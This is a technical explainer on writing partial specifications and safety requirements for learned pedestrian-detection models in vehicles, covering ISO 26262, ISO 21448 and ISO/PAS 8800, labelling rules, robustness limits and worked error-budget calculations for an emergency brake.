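# Specifying Intended Behaviour for Learned Perception Systems and Bounding the Hazards of Their Performance Limits

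## Why the intended behaviour of a perception model is never fully written down

A perception model is a trained computer model that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 23 metres ahead" or "free road up to the next junction". Carmakers use such models for emergency braking and automated driving, and developers in aviation, rail and machinery work on similar ones. Other parts of the machine act on these statements, so a wrong one can injure somebody. Safety engineers normally guard against such errors by writing down what a component must do and checking that it does it, but nobody can write down in full what a perception model must do.

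The reason lies partly in how engineers build these models. People first label a large number of camera images, usually by drawing a box around each pedestrian, car or cyclist. The model itself is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers (its parameters), often many millions of them. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the model's outputs on the labelled images come close to the labels. In symbols, with images x₁ to xₙ and labels y₁ to yₙ, training looks for parameters θ that make the average error

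$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

small, where f is the model and L measures how far an output lies from its label. The developers then run the model on labelled images that they kept out of the training and count its mistakes. At no point in this procedure does anyone have to state what a pedestrian looks like.

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and carries one camera that delivers 10 frames a second. The brakes take hold half a second after the model first reports a pedestrian, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². (These figures are illustrative.) The car covers 6.9 metres during the delay and 16.1 metres while braking (13.9² / (2 × 6)), so it needs about 23 metres to stop. If a person steps out 23 metres ahead, the model must report them in the first frame, because the car moves another 1.4 metres before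 the next one.

### What a specification does in safety engineering

A specification states what a component must do. In the car industry, the main rules for using one come from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers hazards caused by malfunctions. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the procedure. Engineers list the hazards for the whole vehicle, set a safety goal for each, and refine the goals into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements. They check each refinement against the level above it. Once the software exists, they test it against the same requirements in the opposite order, from the smallest unit up to the complete system. Engineers call this the V model because the refinement and testing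 steps form a V when drawn as a diagram.

The developers of a controller that turns a braking request into hydraulic pressure can write a requirement such as "for every request between 0 and 6 m/s², the pressure reaches its target within a given number of milliseconds". A reviewer can check the code against this requirement, and a tester can derive test cases from it at 0 and 6 m/s² and just outside that range. An assessor can trace the requirement to the hazard it is meant to prevent. This trace from code to hazard is a large part of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

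ISO 26262 relies mainly on rigorous development rather than measured error rates. Salay and Czarnecki summarise its principle as an assumption that if developers work with enough rigour for the risk at stake, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable. Most of that rigour consists of checking one work product against another, which depends on the safety requirements being complete. If the sentence about brake pressure left out requests above 4 m/s², every check could pass and the car could still fail to stop.

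### Why "pedestrian" resists specification

Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They build on work by Spanfelner and colleagues, who argued that the perception of an environment may not be completely specifiable. A car moves in a world that people have arranged, so it has to work with human categories. There is evidence that necessary and sufficient conditions capture such categories only in part, and that people also need examples.

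Two difficulties make it hard to specify the intended behaviour completely. First, the boundaries of a category are unclear. A person pushing a bicycle is presumably a pedestrian, but someone has to decide whether a child on a scooter, a road worker sitting on the kerb, or a forearm visible behind a parked van also counts as one. A committee could settle many of these cases. Second, even a definition that everyone accepted would describe people, while the model's input consists of brightness values. No one can say which arrangements of those values show an adult walking across a road in daylight, although anyone can recognise the picture.

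A specification makes a claim about a whole set of inputs, possibly an infinite one, whereas a training set covers only its own members. Salay and Czarnecki therefore reject the view that the labelled images are the specification, even though they record the right outputs. A requirement R on the model has the logical form "for every input x in the domain, R holds between x and f(x)", while a dataset supports only "for these n inputs, f(x) should be y". A colour camera with one million pixels and 256 brightness levels in each of three channels can produce 256 to the power of three million different images. Most of those are noise that a camera would never record on a road, but the images it could record there still outnumber any collection, and nobody has a rule for identifying them.

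Training also cannot replace verification. A model fitted to its examples is, as Salay and Czarnecki put it, "correct by construction" with respect to them, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so its agreement with those examples is not an independent check. Salay and Czarnecki also note that the model may pick up incidental details of the training images, that even a representative collection holds few dangerous situations because these are rarer than harmless ones, and that the world drifts away from the data over time. Testing on images kept out of training does provide an independent check. It gives a useful estimate of how often the model errs on similar images, but it does not tell an assessor which pedestrians the model will miss.

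Salay and Czarnecki also tried to measure how much a missing specification limits verification and testing. They weighted each software verification and testing method in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends it, then calculated the share that an engineer could still apply. Without a specification but with a readable implementation, an engineer could still apply 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the shares are 26% and 97%. A neural network for pedestrian detection lacks both a specification and a readable implementation, and they give no score for that combination. The scores also depend on their own judgement of which methods still apply, and a count of methods is only a rough measure of safety. Even so, the scores are a credible description of how much the classical procedure depends on written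 requirements.

Safety engineers need to specify only the part of a component's behaviour that bears on safety, and Salay and Czarnecki note that the safety requirements are a subset of the full ones. This helps a great deal for many components. It helps less for a pedestrian detector, because its safety requirement is to detect pedestrians, and "pedestrian" is the term that is hard to define. Salay and Czarnecki also note that a person who inspects a trained classifier can spot bad logic without any specification, since everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like. However, large neural networks can rarely be inspected in this way.

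### Hazards without a fault

Suppose the example car drives towards a low sun. The camera and processor work and the software runs as written, but the model fails to detect a person crossing the road. ISO (2022) covers such hazards, which arise without any malfunction, in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality or its implementation, and says the causes it addresses are particularly relevant to machine learning.

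A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition activates it. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process properly because nobody put it into the specification. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit with the same effect, such as a sensor's short range or a lack of computing power.

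When a learned model fails, it is often hard to say whether a requirement was missing or the model was not good enough to meet it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus it was following. The sensors had detected the rear half of the bus, but the tracking system ignored it and kept only the front half. Perhaps no one had specified that an articulated bus is one object with two moving parts, or perhaps someone had and the tracker was not good enough. Both count as functional insufficiencies, so the analysis can go ahead without settling which it was. The repair can't, because a missing requirement needs new wording and probably new labels, while a weak tracker needs to be improved.

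ISO describes the chain of causes that leads from such a weakness to an injury. In the example car, the low sun is the triggering condition, the specific condition in a scenario that activates the insufficiency, which here is the model's poor performance on low-contrast images. The model then fails to report the pedestrian. This is an output insufficiency, a wrong or missing output of one element. No other sensor reports the pedestrian either, so the brakes stay off. ISO calls this the hazardous behaviour, a term it always applies at the level of the vehicle. Harm occurs only if somebody is in the car's path and nobody gains control in time, whether the driver by braking or the pedestrian by jumping back. ISO counts these two conditions as contributing factors and reserves the word "hazard" for what the vehicle's own behaviour causes.

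If the example car also has a radar that would have stopped it, the camera model's weakness leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with a weakness in the radar. The camera model's weakness is then what ISO calls a multiple-point functional insufficiency. If the camera is the only sensor, it is a single-point functional insufficiency. False detections can lead to hazardous behaviour through the same chain. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard for no reason. Foreseeable misuse by the driver can also contribute, either as a triggering condition or as a reason why nobody regains control.

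Engineers then sort scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Once the developers have tested the car against a low sun, that scenario is known, and they can change the design and check the change. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 emphasises verification for known hazardous scenarios. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the developer must show that the residual risk meets acceptance criteria, which are levels of risk fixed in advance. Koopman and Widen describe the whole method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk is left.

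Some of that reduction can be automated. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a program generates obstacle layouts and runs a navigation system through them in a simulator. It labels each layout that leads to a violated safety limit "area 3", the usual term for unknown hazardous scenarios. A labelled layout no longer strictly belongs in area 3, because it is now known. The number of layouts found does not show how many hazardous ones remain unknown.

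### Which standard covers what

Three ISO documents now cover this subject. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a memory error that corrupts the camera image or a programming mistake in the brake controller. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, such as the trouble with the low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends the other two for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It gives guidance on deriving safety requirements for a trained model and on managing its data, so it would apply to a shortage of low-sun images in the training set. It leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to the vehicle-level standards. Salay and Czarnecki complained in 2018 that the SOTIF work, then still in draft, dealt with performance limits at the level of the vehicle and offered no requirements for software development, a gap that ISO/PAS 8800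 partly fills.

Some functions need only two of the three standards. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, assessed a learned estimator of battery charge with just ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, because the estimator has no complex sensors. The pedestrian brake has a camera and a trained model, so its developers need all three.

ISO is revising both of the newer documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. A second edition of ISO 21448 will replace the 2022 text, according to the project page for ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*. Study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026, according to the record for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. This is an early stage, and the 2022 definitions stay in force for now. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects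 for two full international standards on the same subject, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.

### "Specified functionality"

ISO's 2022 definitions define intended functionality as "specified functionality" at the vehicle level, a choice that matters a good deal for learned models. A layperson would instead take the intended functionality of an emergency brake to be what its makers want it to do. Intended behaviour is the behaviour of the specified functionality, and a note explains it as what the developer considers nominal, given the limits inherent in the components and the technology.

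A pedestrian detector therefore has no intended functionality of its own in ISO's sense. Its requirements have to be derived from the intended functionality of the emergency brake.

If the specification does not cover a situation, the model's behaviour in that situation cannot deviate from it. Suppose a tester finds that the model misses a person lying in the road under a blanket. The developers may well have intended nothing for this case, because none of them had thought of it. Under ISO 26262 alone, the inquiry might end there, since ISO writes that the series assumes the intended functionality is safe. ISO 21448 closes this gap by treating the specification itself as potentially at fault if it contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, so a developer cannot excuse the missed pedestrian on the grounds that no requirement mentioned blankets.

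The allowance for technical limits needs closer scrutiny. Suppose tests show that at night the model reports people in dark clothes only within 18 metres. The developers could enter 18 metres in the specification as an inherent limit of the camera, and the model would then meet its specification even though the car needs 23 metres to stop. ISO's wording does not excuse this, because ISO assumes in its notes that the intended behaviour poses no unreasonable risk. The shortfall is still a performance insufficiency if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, and the developers have to slow the car at night, improve the sensing or show that the remaining risk is reasonable. The temptation to write such limits into the specification is stronger with a learned model than with older technology. Engineers can read many of a radar's limits off a data sheet before the design begins, but they discover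 most of a trained model's limits in testing, after the money is spent. An assessor would do well to ask when and why a given limit was added to the specification. ISO also notes that the intended behaviour may not match what the driver expects, and someone who has seen the brake work by day will probably count on it at night.

ISO 21448 allows for gaps in the requirements, many of which developers will find only by experiment. According to Koopman and Widen, it still presumes that the specification can become complete enough before the vehicle goes on sale to rule out unreasonable risk. "Complete enough" is a much weaker condition than "complete", so the argument about pedestrians does not refute this presumption. Whether developers can meet that condition for a category that nobody can define depends on how much of the intended behaviour they can capture with partial specifications, which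 are requirements that exclude some wrong outputs without fixing the right one for every input.

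## Writing down what can be specified

Salay and Czarnecki write a partial specification as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. A model F meets the specification if, for every input I,

$$I \models pre \;\Rightarrow\; (I, F(I)) \models post$$

Whenever the input satisfies the precondition, the input and output together satisfy the postcondition. A complete specification would allow exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one must allow at least one and may allow many. Salay and Czarnecki would accept a partial specification in place of the complete requirements that ISO 26262 assumes, provided that the developers make it as strong as they can and add requirements on the data.

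Customers tend to ask for something much simpler. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies in the Swedish car industry for *Automotive Perception Software Development*. One, who works on vision systems, said that customers usually want the system to "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". The engineers then have to break this down into requirements that each component can meet.

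### Operating conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) serves as the precondition. It is the set of conditions in which the developers specify that a driving function works. For the pedestrian brake, these might be a speed of up to 50 km/h, a paved road, at least 10 lux of light on the road surface (about that of a lit street at night) and no more than 5 mm of rain an hour. Testers can stage scenes just inside and just outside each of these limits, which they could not do for a vague condition such as "good visibility". At 3 lux, which is outside the ODD, the car must not rely on the camera, so it has to warn the driver or switch the function off.

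The ODD does not specify how well the model works inside it. A low sun on a wet road satisfies all four limits, and the developers are unlikely to add a fifth, for glare, until they know that glare is a problem. A safety engineer told Heyn and colleagues that teams develop an ODD by finding events that trigger hazards, adding a limit to the function, and repeating this until the remaining events are acceptable. The ODD is therefore partly a result of testing, and any requirement that depends on it has to change when it does.

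The car also has to detect when it leaves the ODD, often using the same kind of perception model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a motorway function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. The function switches on only when the perception software reports suitable conditions, such as clear lane markings. If the software reports them wrongly, the driver lets go where they still need to steer. The paper's remedy is to require diverse ways of sensing whether the car is inside its ODD. For the pedestrian brake, a separate light sensor could check the lux limit.

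### Object classes and labelling rules

The list of object classes and the labelling rules set the correct answer for each training and test image. They are the project's closest thing to a definition of "pedestrian". For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from companies and research institutes in Europe and heard of uncertainty about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), based on the same interviews, mentions similar doubts about a pedestrian on a scooter.

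For the pedestrian brake, the rules could require annotators to label every living person on or beside the road, whatever they sit on or ride, but not reflections or posters. If a person is partly hidden, annotators would draw the box down to the ground and estimate the part they cannot see.

This last rule directly affects braking. Suppose the software estimates distance from the point where the bottom of the box meets a flat road, and the camera is 1.3 metres above the ground. A person stands 23 metres away, behind a parked car that hides the part of them below 0.9 metres. If the annotators box only what they see, the model learns to end the box at that height. The software then places the person where the line of sight reaches the road, about 75 metres away (23 × 1.3 / (1.3 − 0.9)), and the car does not brake.

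A team can check a labelling rule by giving the same images to several annotators. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues did this for the pedestrians in KITTI, a public collection of driving images, in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025). Annotators first drew a box around every person they could find. For each box, 11 people answered whether the object was a real human, and 11 answered what it was doing. The label is the share who said "yes" to the first question multiplied by the share who said "walking, running or standing" to the second. If all 11 see a real human and 6 of 11 see someone standing, the label is about 0.55.

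The 95% confidence interval for such a label was 0.29 wide on average, compared with 0.41 when the 11 people answered only "Is this a pedestrian?". The two-question version needs twice as many answers, which alone could narrow an interval by about this much, so the improvement may not be due to the better wording. Agreement was usually high, but at least 18% of the pedestrian labels in the original collection were missing or inaccurate. A team that tests its model against the original labels will count some correct detections as false and overlook some misses.

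The rule that Penquitt and colleagues used is clear, but it would be unsafe as the only rule for an emergency brake, because a person sitting or lying in the road does not count as a pedestrian. Agreement between annotators shows that they read a rule in the same way, which they can do even when the rule does not fit the hazard.

Annotators also disagree about where a box should end. Two boxes usually count as matching when their overlap (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) passes a threshold, often one half. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (2026) argues that a fixed threshold discards information about how severe the disagreement is. In the example above, a box that stops at the knees of a 1.75-metre person, half a metre above the ground, has an overlap of 0.71 with the full box and passes easily, but it would place the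 person at 37 metres instead of 23.

*Label Convergence* (2024) argues that contradictory annotations set an upper limit on the score any model can reach, because no model can agree with all of them. If a required score is above this limit, testing against those labels cannot show that a model meets it.

### Training and test data

Labelling rules do not specify which situations the collection must contain. Salay and Czarnecki use a method from software testing to specify them. Engineers divide the input space into groups of inputs that they expect the model to treat alike, and require examples from the different combinations. The engineers require more examples where an error would do more harm.

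For the pedestrian brake, four lighting conditions, three degrees of occlusion, two kinds of clothing and four postures give 96 combinations. A requirement might ask for 200 different people in each, and for 1,000 where a half-hidden person in dark clothes steps out at dusk. Such a requirement can be checked by counting, and it rules out a dataset made up mostly of people walking in sunshine. An interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that most datasets capture sunny conditions and that models struggle in rain or at night.

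It is still unclear whether 200 people are enough and how much they differ from one another. An interviewee who works on annotation asked Heyn and colleagues how to measure whether a dataset has enough children and enough variety among them, and they found no common metric for this. A factor that nobody listed, such as umbrellas, can be missing from all 96 combinations even when the count is correct.

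### Properties of the output

A program can check some properties of an output without knowing the right answer. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish sufficient from necessary conditions. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture, is very probably a pedestrian, so these features are a sufficient condition. They aren't a necessary one, because someone in a wheelchair isn't standing. The condition is also difficult to apply, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in terms of pixels as "pedestrian" is, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem.

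Necessary conditions are often easier to use. Their example is that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall, which a program can check by calculating the pedestrian's height from the height of the box and the distance. They also suggest that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road and cannot be in a shop window, where the figure may be a mannequin.

Continuity over time is another such condition. The example car moves 1.4 metres between frames, and a person running towards it adds perhaps 0.4 metres. If the model reports the same pedestrian at 23 metres in one frame and 15 metres in the next, at least one report is wrong, though the check can't show which.

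Most of these conditions catch false detections rather than missed ones. A model that never reports anybody violates none of them, and a person missed in every frame causes no break in continuity. The conditions can also add missed detections if the software deletes every output that violates one. If the distance estimate is 40% too long, a person 1.80 metres tall is calculated to be 2.52 metres tall, and the height check removes them. The shop-window rule would remove somebody walking out through a glass door. A violation is therefore better evidence that the perception output is unreliable than that the road is clear.

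### Invariances

Other requirements compare the outputs for two related inputs. In the notation of Salay and Czarnecki, a change g of the input is an invariant of the model if

$$F(g(I)) = F(I) \quad \text{for every input } I$$

If g dims the picture slightly, for example, the model should still report the same pedestrian. An equivariant instead requires the output to change in step with the input, so that F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). If g shifts the scene ten pixels to the right, g′ shifts the box by the same amount.

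To check the pedestrian brake, a tester can take 1,000 images that contain pedestrians, dim each by a third and list those in which the model no longer detects the person. The test needs no new labels. Developers can enlarge the training set in the same way, by adding artificial snow to a labelled picture and keeping the label.

Such a requirement rules out a model that stops detecting a pedestrian when a cloud dims the scene. But a model that misses the pedestrian in both pictures still meets it, so an invariance has to be paired with a required detection rate. The formula also puts no limit on g. If the tester dims a picture far enough, the pedestrian is no longer visible, and a model that still reports one has no evidence for it in the picture. Someone therefore has to decide how much dimming the model must tolerate.

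### Limits taken from human vision

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use experiments to set the limit on how much change a model must tolerate. The model must tolerate a change up to the point where the change affects what people recognise.

They first needed one scale for changes as different as frost and blur. Their measure, Δv, builds on visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality. VIF is 1 if the changed image x′ is as good as the original x, and it falls towards 0 as the image gets worse. Hu and colleagues define

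$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if people cannot see the change or it improves the image} \\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They chose the changes using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. They kept the 954 of its 1,470 entries that a change to a single image can represent, then compared 50 ready-made image transformations with those entries and selected eight of the transformations for the experiment.

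About 2,000 paid online workers took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then labelled it "car" or "not car". Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of an original and a changed image. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δv and used a statistical test to find two limits. At t_c, people's accuracy drops significantly below their accuracy on the originals. At t_p, their answers for the two images in a pair start to differ significantly more often than they do for pairs with barely any change.

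Each limit gives one requirement. The first, correctness-preservation, is

$$m(f, f^*, P_{T,t_c}) \;\ge\; m(f, f^*, P_X)$$

Here m is the accuracy of the model f measured against the true labels f*, P_X is the distribution of original images, and P with the subscript T,t_c is the distribution of images that transformation T has changed by no more than t_c. The model must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. The second requirement, prediction-preservation, is

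$$s(f, P_{T,t_p}) \;\ge\; s(f, P_{T,\epsilon})$$

where s is the share of images for which the model's answer survives the change, and ε is a very small change. This one needs no labels. For photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, the limits were as follows.

| Change to the image | t_c (accuracy) | t_p (same answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
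| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, Hu and colleagues also give 0.80 and 0.86 elsewhere in the paper.)

They then tested 13 trained image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. ResNet50, a widely used model, failed even though added noise lowered its accuracy only from 99.53% to 99.08%. To pass, a model's estimated drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. For ResNet50 the sum is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061, or about 0.015. A model with no drop at all would almost always fail too, because passing requires proof that there is not even a tiny drop. An engineer who adopts the method should therefore state a tolerated drop.

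Some drops were large enough to matter under any such allowance. On CIFAR-10, a separate collection of low-resolution pictures, changes in contrast cut one model's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%. The two requirements also reveal different weaknesses. Under JPEG compression, one of seven models ranked second for preserving its accuracy and last for preserving its answers.

These limits could not be copied into the specification of the pedestrian brake, because the participants looked for cars and the models gave one answer for a whole picture, whereas the brake has to find a person somewhere in a street. Hu and colleagues restrict each limit to one kind of image, and for frost t_c is 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A new experiment with pedestrians would need little viewing time, since 5,000 views of 200 milliseconds add up to 1,000 seconds for each transformation. The scale is a harder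 problem. Δv describes the whole picture, but a blur that leaves a nearby person recognisable can hide someone 40 metres away, so the limits would have to depend on distance too.

Human vision is also the wrong limit for some hazards. The method sets no requirements for the model beyond the point where people begin to fail, but drivers overlook people in dark clothes at night, and an emergency brake is meant to act when the driver has failed. If the risk analysis shows that the car must stop for people whom drivers cannot see, the developers have to require more than human sight and may need another sensor, such as a thermal camera. The human limit is stricter than necessary for other hazards, such as when a person is behind a fence and the car cannot reach them.

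The participants' task was easier than a driver's in one respect, because they only had to look for cars and knew that many of the pictures contained one. But they had only 200 milliseconds, in which the example car travels 2.8 metres, while a driver can watch a moving scene for several seconds. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger, so the limits may be too strict or too lenient for a road. Unlike a brightness range that an engineer picked by feel, however, they have a documented origin.

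### How teams write these requirements

Few of the people whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed in 2021 and 2022 described documents as precise as this. One interviewee described a data specification as a Word document that gives the distribution and quantity of the data to collect. Companies increasingly sent annotation work to outside suppliers, often without clear requirements. One interviewee had seen hundreds of annotators interpret the same specification differently, so the same type of object was labelled as different classes in different images. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than bounding boxes that are a few pixels off. Practitioners at a workshop also ranked consistency first among annotation problems, but it received only five of 31 votes (16%), one more than each of the next three problems.

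In interviews held in 2024 and 2025, Saeeda and colleagues found that companies now keep their guidelines under version control, at least in principle, and measure agreement between annotators. The complaints had changed little. Interviewees raised gaps in the rules for rare cases in 16 of 19 interviews, and one data scientist saw a contradiction in asking for guidelines that are both concise and complete. An expert at an annotation company said that annotators should not have to read 140 pages.

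Teams often add a rule only after annotators have found a case the existing rules don't cover, so later batches of images follow different rules from earlier ones. One interviewee could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. Tight budgets make this worse, and one team cut its manual checks from 10% to 5%. An assessor should therefore ask which version of the rules applies to each batch of labels.

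Neither group of researchers measured how often annotators disagree. Saeeda and colleagues report an agreement of 0.8, but it is between two researchers who coded the interview transcripts. The KITTI figures better indicate the size of the problem, though they cover only one dataset and one class.

### From the vehicle's requirements to the model's

ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a way to connect these partial specifications to the vehicle. They start from a safety requirement that the vehicle-level analysis has assigned to the trained model. They then refine it by describing the input space (the situations and objects the model will encounter) and naming the properties the model must have there, such as robustness to changes in the image.

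For the pedestrian brake, the developers could start with "report a person in the car's path in time to stop". They then add a situation from the input space (half-hidden people in dark clothes at dusk) and a desired property (robustness to changes in brightness). This gives a testable requirement that the model must report an agreed share of people in time in this situation, and that the share must fall by no more than an agreed amount when the tester changes the brightness within a stated limit. The data requirements then need an entry for this situation, and the labelling rules have to cover half-hidden people.

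The method helps only if developers apply it to the right models. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends its guidance for AI models in safety-critical components, particularly where the risk can be linked to the model's behaviour. Many teams instead use the ISO 26262 rating, in which "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the unintended activation of their hands-off function QM, partly because the driver remains responsible for the car. In their SOTIF analysis of the same function, they still found a hazard that could cause severe injuries, and they traced one possible cause to a flaw in what the perception model had learned. A team that relied on the QM rating would have written no AI safety requirements for this model. The case is an illustration, since they assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not calculate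 it.

The number of requirements grows quickly. With 96 combinations of conditions and five desired properties, the pedestrian brake would already have 480. Developers cannot give all of them equal attention. They have to work out which matter most, and what the agreed shares should be, from the vehicle's hazards, because the input space does not contain this information.

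## Deriving perception requirements from vehicle hazards

The developers of the pedestrian brake still need to determine what share of people the model must report in time. They can do this by starting with what the car must not do and working back through the software to the model. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that published safety arguments tend to omit this step. One template they reviewed includes a limit on crashes per million miles and a claim that a detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of images, but does not connect the two.

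### From hazards to perception errors

Engineers find the hazards by taking each thing the vehicle should do and asking what happens if it does it too little, too much or not at all. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) applies this method to a car that should brake for a stationary vehicle. If the car brakes too little or not at all, it hits the stationary vehicle. If it brakes too hard, another vehicle may hit it from behind. The same method gives three hazardous behaviours for the pedestrian brake.

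| What the car does | Who may be hurt | Perception errors that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not brake | The pedestrian | The model misses the person in every frame, places them outside the car's path, or classifies them as something harmless, such as a plastic bag |
| Brakes late or too weakly | The pedestrian, at a lower impact speed | The model reports the person late, places them too far away, or loses them after braking has begun |
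| Brakes for nothing | People in the car and in vehicles behind it | The model reports a person who is not there, or places someone on the pavement in the road |

Confusing two classes matters only if the brake controller treats them differently. A pedestrian whom the model classifies as a cyclist is in no extra danger if the controller brakes the same way for both. But if the controller is programmed to assume that cyclists clear the lane sooner, the same error can prevent braking.

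### How late a report can be

The example car needs about 23 metres to stop. If a pedestrian first becomes visible at 40 metres, the model has to confirm the pedestrian within the next 17 metres of travel. The car covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, during which the camera delivers about 12 frames.

If the braking starts d metres too late, the car reaches the pedestrian at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{2ad}$$

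where a is the deceleration, here 6 m/s². A report that comes one frame (1.4 metres) too late leads to an impact at 15 km/h. Three frames make it 25 km/h, and five make it 33 km/h. The first late frame adds more speed than any later one, so the requirement should limit how often the report is late at all. A limit on the average delay would allow a few very late reports among many early ones.

The effect of a wrong distance estimate depends on the controller. A controller might avoid needless braking by waiting until the estimated distance has fallen to 23 metres. If the estimate is 10% too long, the car starts to brake when the person is 20.9 metres away, and hits them at 18 km/h. Czarnecki and Kuwajima analyse a gentler controller, which is designed to stop 5 metres short of the obstacle and keeps recalculating how hard the car must brake. Even if the car always applied only half the braking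 needed, it would overshoot the planned stopping point by less than 2 metres, because the calculated braking would increase as the gap closed. The first controller cannot compensate by braking harder when it already needs its full 6 m/s².

### From frames to encounters

Developers usually measure errors per frame, but the pedestrian's safety depends on the whole encounter. Salay and colleagues connect the two by splitting the probability of a crash into three factors:

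$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{error pattern} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{error pattern, scenario})$$

An error pattern is a sequence of errors long enough to be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that once every 100,000 km somebody steps in front of the car and the driver does not react, and that the developers accept one resulting collision every 100 million km. If they cautiously assume that every error pattern ends in a collision, they can allow the model to produce one in at most one in 1,000 such encounters.

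Now suppose that tests show the model missing pedestrians in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all 12 frames is 0.05¹², or about 2 in 10¹⁶. If they are fully correlated, so that the model misses the same people in every frame, the chance is 5%, which is 50 times the allowance. A model could meet the target while missing pedestrians in up to 56% of frames if its misses were independent, but in only 0.1% if they were fully correlated.

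Most models presumably lie between the two. If r is the probability that another miss follows a miss, the chance of missing all 12 frames is 0.05 × r¹¹. This gives about 2 in 100,000 for r = 0.5, 0.4% for r = 0.8 and 1.6% for r = 0.9, so the model already fails the target at r = 0.8. The formula also understates the risk because it treats all pedestrians alike. If the model never recognises people under umbrellas, and they account for one encounter in 1,000, these misses add only a tenth of a percentage point to the frame error but use up the entire allowance.

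Salay and colleagues analysed PointPillars, a real detector that finds objects in laser scanner measurements. In their scenario, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h and receives 10 frames a second. A tracker, software that links detections over time, keeps track of the vehicle until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. They calculated from physics and simulation that the brakes would then have to stay off for at least five more frames to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the vehicle at least 14 times in an approach of at most 55 frames.

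The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames. Salay and colleagues raised this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error, and calculated the chance of 14 or more misses as

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}\,0.067^{\,l}\,0.933^{\,55-l} \approx 1.15\times10^{-5}$$

The developers had only 67 frames of crowded scenes. The measured error rate there was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but allowing for sampling error raised it to 11.0%, and raised the chance of a dangerous pattern to about 2 in 1,000. Crowded scenes made up about 4% of the data but contributed almost 90% of the combined chance of a dangerous pattern, which was 1 in 10,000 per approach. The measurements do not show that the detector is worse in crowds, so the developers should first collect more crowded frames.

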